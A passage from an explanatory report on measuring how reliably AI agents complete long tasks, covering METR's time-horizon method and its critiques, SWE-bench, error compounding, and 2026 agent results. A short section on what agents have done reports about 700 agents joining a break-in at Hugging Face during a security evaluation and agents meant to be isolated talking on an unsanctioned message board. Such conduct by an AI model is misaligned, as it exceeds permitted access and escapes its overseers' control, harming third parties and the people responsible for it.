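The model has to look in the record for everything it has learned about the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them had effects in the outside world: renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person.

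The first general agents to attract wide attention were Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, in the spring of 2023. Both put GPT-4 or a similar model in a loop and had it write its own list of subtasks. They often got stuck repeating the same search or drifted from the goal. On WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation shopping sites and forums, the best GPT-4 agent that year completed 14%, while people completed 78%.

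METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, later examined why such agents failed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted failed runs by cause, using 31 from a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from the reasoning model o1.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
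| Gave up or stopped too early | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoned or calculated wrongly | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The two columns cover different tasks, because o1 solved many of the tasks that GPT-4 failed. Even so, o1 rarely repeated failed actions, which had been GPT-4's most common problem.

### Repairing real software

In October 2023 Jimenez, Yang and others at Princeton and Chicago released SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects. An AI system receives a project's code and the text of one report or request, and has to change the code to resolve it. It succeeds if the changed code passes the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own solution, without breaking anything that worked before.

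Claude 2, the best of the first models tested on SWE-bench, solved about 2% of the problems. It had to write each change in a single attempt, using files that a search program had selected. In the spring of 2024, a Princeton team gave GPT-4 commands to search, edit and test code repeatedly, and it solved 12.5%. OpenAI then had programmers check the problems, and in August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems with clear wording and fair tests. The best GPT-4o agent solved 33% of these, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% two months later. According to a comment under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, the best score was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% in November.

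Programmers would recognise these tasks as real work, but the original fixes are public, so models may have seen some of them in training. A score of 75% on SWE-bench Verified also does not show whether an agent can handle a job twice as long as the benchmark's tasks.

### Why small gains in reliability matter

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and that errors are independent and final. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ, the same multiplication that made exact-match scores jump. The number of steps it completes half the time is

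n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one point between the second row and the third, but the agent can now finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Accuracy of 99% per step gets it through 69 steps, 99.5% through 138 and 99.75% through 277, so accuracy seems to level off while the length of task grows exponentially.

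Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models make errors at a constant rate. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet the best model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point, so its accuracy must have fallen during the runs.

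To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, error-free record almost perfectly, but earlier errors still reduced their accuracy. A language model learns to continue a text in the way it began, so after many wrong sums it is likely to produce another.

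Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate on turn 100 whether all the earlier answers were right or all were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened their tendency to continue the pattern, or they may have worked out each turn afresh.

Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without it, none of the largest models managed more than six. DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, the last two results correspond to 99.95% and 99.99% accuracy per step, a difference that hardly any ordinary test could detect. Adding numbers is very different from running a project, though, and Sinha and colleagues consider success at this addition task necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

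### Errors that an agent can undo

The formula doesn't hold when agents can recover from errors. In programming they often can, because failed tests reveal errors. Suppose an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but notices and fixes four out of five. Only 1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps, rather than 14. Catching more errors therefore lets agents finish longer tasks, just as making fewer errors does. This may be why o1 got further than GPT-4, which kept retrying what had failed.

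Recovering from errors takes extra steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long run may reflect failures rather than ability. Some errors can't be undone, such as a message sent to the wrong person. The formula is therefore most accurate for mistakes that are irreversible or that nobody notices, and it underestimates agents that can test their own work.

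### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is also a poor way to compare agents, because one agent may write in a single action what another writes in ten. Kwa and colleagues measured a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to finish it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

The original study, from March 2025, used 170 tasks, 66 of which take a few seconds each, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and working out how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take 8 to 30 hours and include making a program that tests financial trades run 30 times faster.

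The method has four stages.

1. Professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks while METR times them. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Where no usable time existed, as for 21 of the tasks, researchers estimated it.
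2. The agent attempts each task about eight times (six in METR's later practice), and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark is the level a person reaches.
3. The researchers fit a curve to the results, giving less weight to each task that has many close relatives in the set.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

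The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are two numbers fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 and the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

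For GPT-5, METR first reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Together these give β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 0.81, and the curve predicts:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. GPT-5 fails some tasks that take a person a few minutes and completes some that take all day. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of about two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

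The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not how long the agent works. GPT-5 usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person. METR timed people who were new to the project, as a freelancer would be. In one comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it, and agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times.

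### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's data also fitted a simpler curve. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's success rate on a task that takes a human t minutes would then be 0.5^(t/h), where h is the agent's half-life in minutes. This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps.

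Ord's model would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. The model also implies that tasks must be much shorter for an agent to finish them more reliably. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Its 99% horizon would be less than a minute under Ord's model.

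People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. About half of METR's human attempts succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was over 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the long-task results might come disproportionately from the most able people.

Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a curve that let the rate rise or fall. The new fits suggested that agents' failure rate falls as a task proceeds, and that people's falls faster. But Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that METR's curve cannot show whether the rate falls within a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average success rate is then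 50% on one-hour tasks, 41% on two-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, these would be 50%, 25% and 6%. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within each task, because agents fail most of the hard tasks early and the tasks that remain are mostly easy.

METR's data contain a lot of this variation. When an agent attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% or so we would expect if success depended only on task length.

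Zhao also tested the half-life model's assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first half. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. A 16-hour task may therefore be harder than two 8-hour tasks in a row, even before the agent makes its first mistake.

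The choice of curve may not matter much for estimating horizons. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with exponential decay on mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons.

### From two seconds to five hours

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to models released since 2019. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest at the time of the study, about an hour. The longest horizon doubled roughly every seven months over that period. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at the same pace. The researchers later added o3, whose horizon was clearly above the long-run trend, a sign that progress might have sped up in 2024.

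Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the trend appeared only because their tasks were neat and self-contained. They scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on others of the same length, but improved on them at a similar pace. On SWE-bench Verified, where programmers had estimated how long each problem would take, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over the same period. Kwa and colleagues suspected that the SWE-bench estimates were too short for the easier problems, because the estimates assumed a programmer who already knew the code.

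In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* extended the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on.

| Model | Released | First estimate, minutes | Revised estimate, minutes | 95% interval, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
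| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 on the new ones, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17.

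Part of this speed-up came from the change in tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. METR re-tested only 14 models and kept its old figures for everything before 2023. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, it would have been just under two hours when Opus 4.5 came out. Opus 4.5 scored nearly three times that, but GPT-4's score could be off by a factor of two, and comparing two models is not enough to establish a faster trend.

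### How far to trust the numbers

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In its March 2026 note on modelling choices, METR compared estimates with measured times where both existed and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured times. Individual human attempts were not much better, with 80% within a factor of three.

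Random errors in the estimated task lengths make the strongest agents look better than they are, because the tasks listed as longest probably include several whose length somebody overestimated. METR's rough correction lowers the longest 50% horizons by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A consistent error would be worse because, as METR (2026) acknowledged in an earlier note, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could also be wrong if the estimates for long tasks are all too high or all too low.

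The fitted curve can also distort the horizon estimates. It has only two adjustable parameters, so a steep curve must predict near-certain success on very short tasks. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter.

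Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying the time horizon by a given amount represents the same progress everywhere on the scale. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, and allowed the relationship between human completion time and difficulty to be nonlinear. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as tenfold gains on METR's chart.

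Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's. It mainly changed the estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4. But when they plotted each model's general ability instead of its horizon, the points almost exactly matched METR's original chart. So the steady rise in ability seems real, but how to translate it into minutes is in doubt. They also warn that there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks longer than those in the current set.

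The most recent check, from late November 2026, is reassuring about the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if every human time were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. Including people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the rest and could change the doubling time.

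Such errors have little effect on the doubling time because the horizons cover such a wide range. Opus 4.5's horizon is nearly 10,000 times GPT-2's, or about 13 doublings, so an error of a factor of two at one end changes the count by only one. The same error matters much more over the two years since 2024, so the 89-day figure is far less certain than the 196-day one.

The past rate is also not enough to predict future progress. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four differently shaped trends to the data. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

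Another proposal is to compare agents with people instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. People also fail long tasks, and only 286 of 558 human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an agent is still more reliable than a person. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. However, it depends on where two gently sloping curves cross, so a small error in either curve can change it a lot. Some of the human failures were also unrelated to task difficulty.

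None of these corrections helps if the tasks are unrepresentative. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at its screen. Other benchmarks show similar growth, but Nathan Witkin, who wrote the essay *Against the METR Graph*, argued on the news site Transformer that this is weak confirmation, because many of those benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and artificial tasks, and the leading laboratories train their models for all of them. METR accepts part of this argument, acknowledging that agents may do better on tasks a program can mark than on ordinary work, because any such task can also be used for training.

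### When an hour became possible

Agents improved steadily on METR's scale, perhaps faster from 2024. Ryan Greenblatt had thought that larger reinforcement learning runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by the summer of 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps.

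The trend was steady, but it passed a practical threshold between 2023 and the end of 2025. Kwa and colleagues judged that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as paid projects take about an hour. In 2023, GPT-4's time horizon was a few minutes, enough to look something up or write a short function for a person who did the rest. By the end of 2025, an agent could attempt a small project from start to finish and succeed more often than not.

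Whether people could rely on an agent depended on how easily they could check its results. If a set of tests shows whether a program works, an agent that succeeds half the time can save a lot of work, because its user can discard the failures and run it again. Where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, METR's January 2026 note suggests that a success rate of 98% or more may be necessary. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 varied tasks at every length, almost none of them faulty.

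The task set was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 within three months, and it failed so few of the tasks that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave its 12-hour horizon an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

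## 2026: agents that finish a day's work or more

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who had led AI development at Tesla, was publicly sceptical of AI agents. Three months later he was writing most of his code by describing it in English. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he said that Claude and OpenAI's Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December and set off a phase change in software engineering.

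Karpathy soon put it more strongly, saying that agents had barely worked before December and had since become reliable. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes a dashboard for analysing video that an agent built for him. Karpathy typed a description, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished program. He thought that three months earlier the job would have taken a whole weekend.

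Other programmers also noticed the improvement, but not all of them saw it as a single jump. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a programmer's account of using these agents, describes large improvements in the summer of 2025 and again in December and January. It roughly estimates that agents helped with 20% of the writer's coding effort in August and about 60% after the winter, though the agents still sometimes needed help and direction.

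Better evidence comes from a METR trial that can no longer measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. AI models from early 2025 had slowed these developers down, but newer models speed developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Some developers refused to take part, or kept back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helped most. Many developers were also running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. Whatever the exact speed-up, the developers who turned down the study to avoid working without AI have come to rely on it.

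### A threshold on a steady trend

The measured trend shows no clear break at the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 5.3 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, the doubling time METR estimates for the period since 2023, it would have reached about 8 hours when Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but 8 hours is well inside the uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

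A steady trend can produce a sudden change in how people work. Suppose a task takes a programmer four hours, and delegating it requires two hours to write instructions and check the result. If the agent fails, the programmer also has to do the task by hand. Delegating then saves 4p − 2 hours on average, where p is the agent's chance of success. The table uses METR's horizons and assumes that success falls with task length as gradually as it did for GPT-5.

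| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Chance of finishing a four-hour task | Average time saved by delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 48% | −6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 56% | 14 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 71% | 50 minutes |

In this example, delegating goes from a slight waste of time to a clear saving within six months. Programmers who need less time to check the results would have switched earlier, and those working on code where mistakes have serious consequences would have switched later or not at all. This could be why one programmer remembers a single turning point in December and another remembers two improvements. Agents seem to have passed a practical threshold for a lot of programming around the turn of 2026, and the existing trend is enough to explain it.

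### Why METR could no longer measure the best models

Scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch up near the top. On MMLU, leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The uncertainty range of a time horizon instead widens when a model fails too few tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do, because the failures set an upper limit on the horizon.

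Suppose METR's 31 longest tasks all took people 16 hours. By the same calculation as above, a model with a 12-hour horizon would finish about 14 of them, and a model with a 20-hour horizon about 17. Luck alone could easily produce that difference. Joel Becker of METR, who remembered the estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 14 and a half hours, told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed it to eight or 20.

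METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon. The results could rule out a short horizon, but they were about equally consistent with many long ones.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and a single attempt is a poor measure of how long the task takes. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for projects lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs. Long projects are also harder to grade, because their goals often change and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

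Another approach keeps the task the same and changes the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This method avoids needing a task that the model cannot finish. But the study was a pilot on a single task whose result can be measured by timing the script, and it tested people working with a model rather than a model working alone.

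METR also had early access to Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It based the first judgment mainly on a test in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

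### METR's November update

On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks. The new set includes much longer tasks than the old one, and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence about work that matters for AI research.

The horizon kept growing on tasks with checkable results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time, about 110 days, multiplies the horizon by ten in a year and falls between METR's earlier estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would grow from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to 40 hours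 in about ten and a half months, or by October 2026, so the week-long tasks continued the recent trend.

The one-week figure is less certain than the general trend, because it again relies on estimates of how long many of the longest tasks take humans. It is also still based on only a 50% success rate.

Results were weaker on the open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, links this gap to training, because reinforcement learning is harder to use when no program can check the answer. For example, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may still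 disagree.

Published accounts conflict on the test designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment. The first two statements could both be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth a researcher's time. On any of these readings, the models had improved at the task but could not yet replace a METR researcher. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

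Another test of research judgment gives less reason to think that models are improving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers estimated that people would agree on 77%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the original 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test cannot show that models got worse, but none of the three stronger models showed any gain.

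### What agents have done

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took nearly 20,000 hours of agent work in total. In early October, the new system's function was still unknown.

It is also unclear how much credit the agents deserve for the discovery. CNN reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.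 The search was impressive in scale, but it is weak evidence that agents can choose a promising scientific question on their own.

Software benchmarks have moved towards the standard that working programmers apply. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench would have rejected many of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The coding company Cognition designed FrontierCode 2.0, released in October, to grade changes by whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison, so a maintainer would still have to review every change and reject about half.

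Agents have also worked together towards a goal nobody assigned them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

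In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

In November the company published success rates for agents on its own employees' work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. Even with these success rates, agents were evidently useful to OpenAI's heaviest users, who ran up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding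 agents.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used such data to argue that the usual forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do. Naam converted each model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index into a METR-style horizon and compared it with the length of task on which the company itself observed 80% success. The index-based estimate was 33 times longer than the observed horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google.

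The observed horizons were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam estimates that the best models of September 1, 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend, although four months is a short period for measuring growth.

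An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is consistent with finishing nearly half of all tasks lasting two to four hours if agents' success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A curve of METR's type drawn through the two results gives a 50% horizon of about two hours, roughly eleven times the 80% horizon. On METR's original tasks, the 50% horizon was only four to six times the 80% horizon.

One criticism in Naam's article is that some of the tasks may be impossible for any agent, for example because the instructions leave out something essential. Such tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible whatever their length, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its success rate on those falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did on METR's tasks, the impossible tasks shorten its 80% horizon by a factor of nearly six, but its 50%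 horizon by only about a third.

METR's own 80% horizons also call for some caution. METR notes that an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its fitted curve becomes flatter.

Impossible tasks explain only part of the difference. At 50% success, METR's figure of a working week is still almost 20 times OpenAI's two hours. Part of the rest may come from how the two organisations measure human time. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as regular staff in its own comparison. If OpenAI's task lengths assume a researcher who already knows the code, two hours on its scale could be 10 to 36 hours on METR's. That would account for most of the gap, but the 5-to-18 range comes from a single small comparison.

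Critics have also suggested to Naam that the capabilities index might be the wrong measure to convert, and that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies. Such a lead would affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, because those compare estimates and observations for the same model. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data detailed enough for the same comparison.

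Naam's data are therefore a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over. An employee who already knows the code and wants an agent to succeed four times out of five should expect it to manage much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. The data are less convincing as evidence that the chart is wrong, because the two sets of figures use different tasks and probably different measures of how long people take to do them. Naam's data also cover too few months to show whether the gap will keep growing.

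### Reliability and whole jobs

An average success rate also leaves out things an employer would want to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves consistently when it repeats a task, copes with small changes in its instructions or surroundings, fails in predictable cases, and avoids errors that do serious harm. The researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

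Two imaginary agents show why consistency matters. Both succeed 70% of the time. The first always completes the same seven tasks out of ten, so its user soon learns which three to keep. The second has a 70% chance on each of the ten, and gets any particular task right five times in a row with a probability of only 17%. An ordinary benchmark gives the two the same score, but only the first could take over a task that has to be done every day. (On METR's tasks, most agents were closer to the first kind.)

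Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. A high index score therefore does not guarantee work that meets Epoch's standard, though a model that falls short of it can still save an employee time.

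Even agents that reliably complete tasks might not replace the people who assign them. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between delegating a task, automating it and automating the whole process it belongs to. In software, the main example, many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need programmers. They release new versions somewhat faster, though it remains unclear how much their users benefit. The teams are also discovering problems, such as code that is hard to maintain and staff who burn out.

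Narayanan expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would do the work between tasks, such as deciding what to do next, which is essential but hard to write down. On this view, even automating every task in most office jobs would not bring a sudden change, because progress would still have to wait for people.

This prediction depends on the work between tasks staying hard for agents. Narayanan's group found that agents doing open-ended research are limited in creativity and judgment, but Narayanan accepts that AI might overcome those limits soon and does not rest the argument on them. METR and Baig also tested agents' judgment and found them weak at this kind of work in 2026. A programmer who lets an agent write the code may therefore still spend much of the day deciding what it should build and whether the result is good enough.

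## 2026: testing for a change in the pace of progress

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents. If agents help researchers build better models, and those models make better agents, progress could speed up. In November 2026 METR concluded that this was probably happening at Anthropic, whose models were improving about twice as fast as before. That claim is easier to judge with an understanding of how researchers distinguish a lasting change in the pace of progress from a single large improvement.

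### A jump or a steeper slope

Suppose a capability score has been rising by 15 points a year, and a new model lands 6 points above the line. If this is a one-off jump, the developer is about five months ahead of schedule and stays five months ahead. If the slope has doubled, the gap grows by another 15 points every year. An analyst can look for both at once by fitting one line before a date T and another after it:

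before T: score = a + b × t

after T: score = a + b × t + J + c × (t − T)

Here t is time, b is the old slope, J is the size of the jump and c is the extra slope.

With only one model released after T, an analyst cannot separate J from c, because either could explain the high score. Two models give only a rough estimate of the slope. If each score is typically off by 2 points, the slope's typical error is 11 points a year when the models are released three months apart, which is most of the old slope, and about 3 points a year when they are released a year apart. An analyst who chooses T after looking at the data may also mistake a run of lucky scores for a break.

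### How the capabilities index works

All of this presupposes a score whose units mean the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units from a formula that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The researchers know only the scores, and look for the values of C, D and α that fit them best.

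Researchers can use the formula to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. One example has three models and two benchmarks, with both slopes set to 1 to simplify the arithmetic.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

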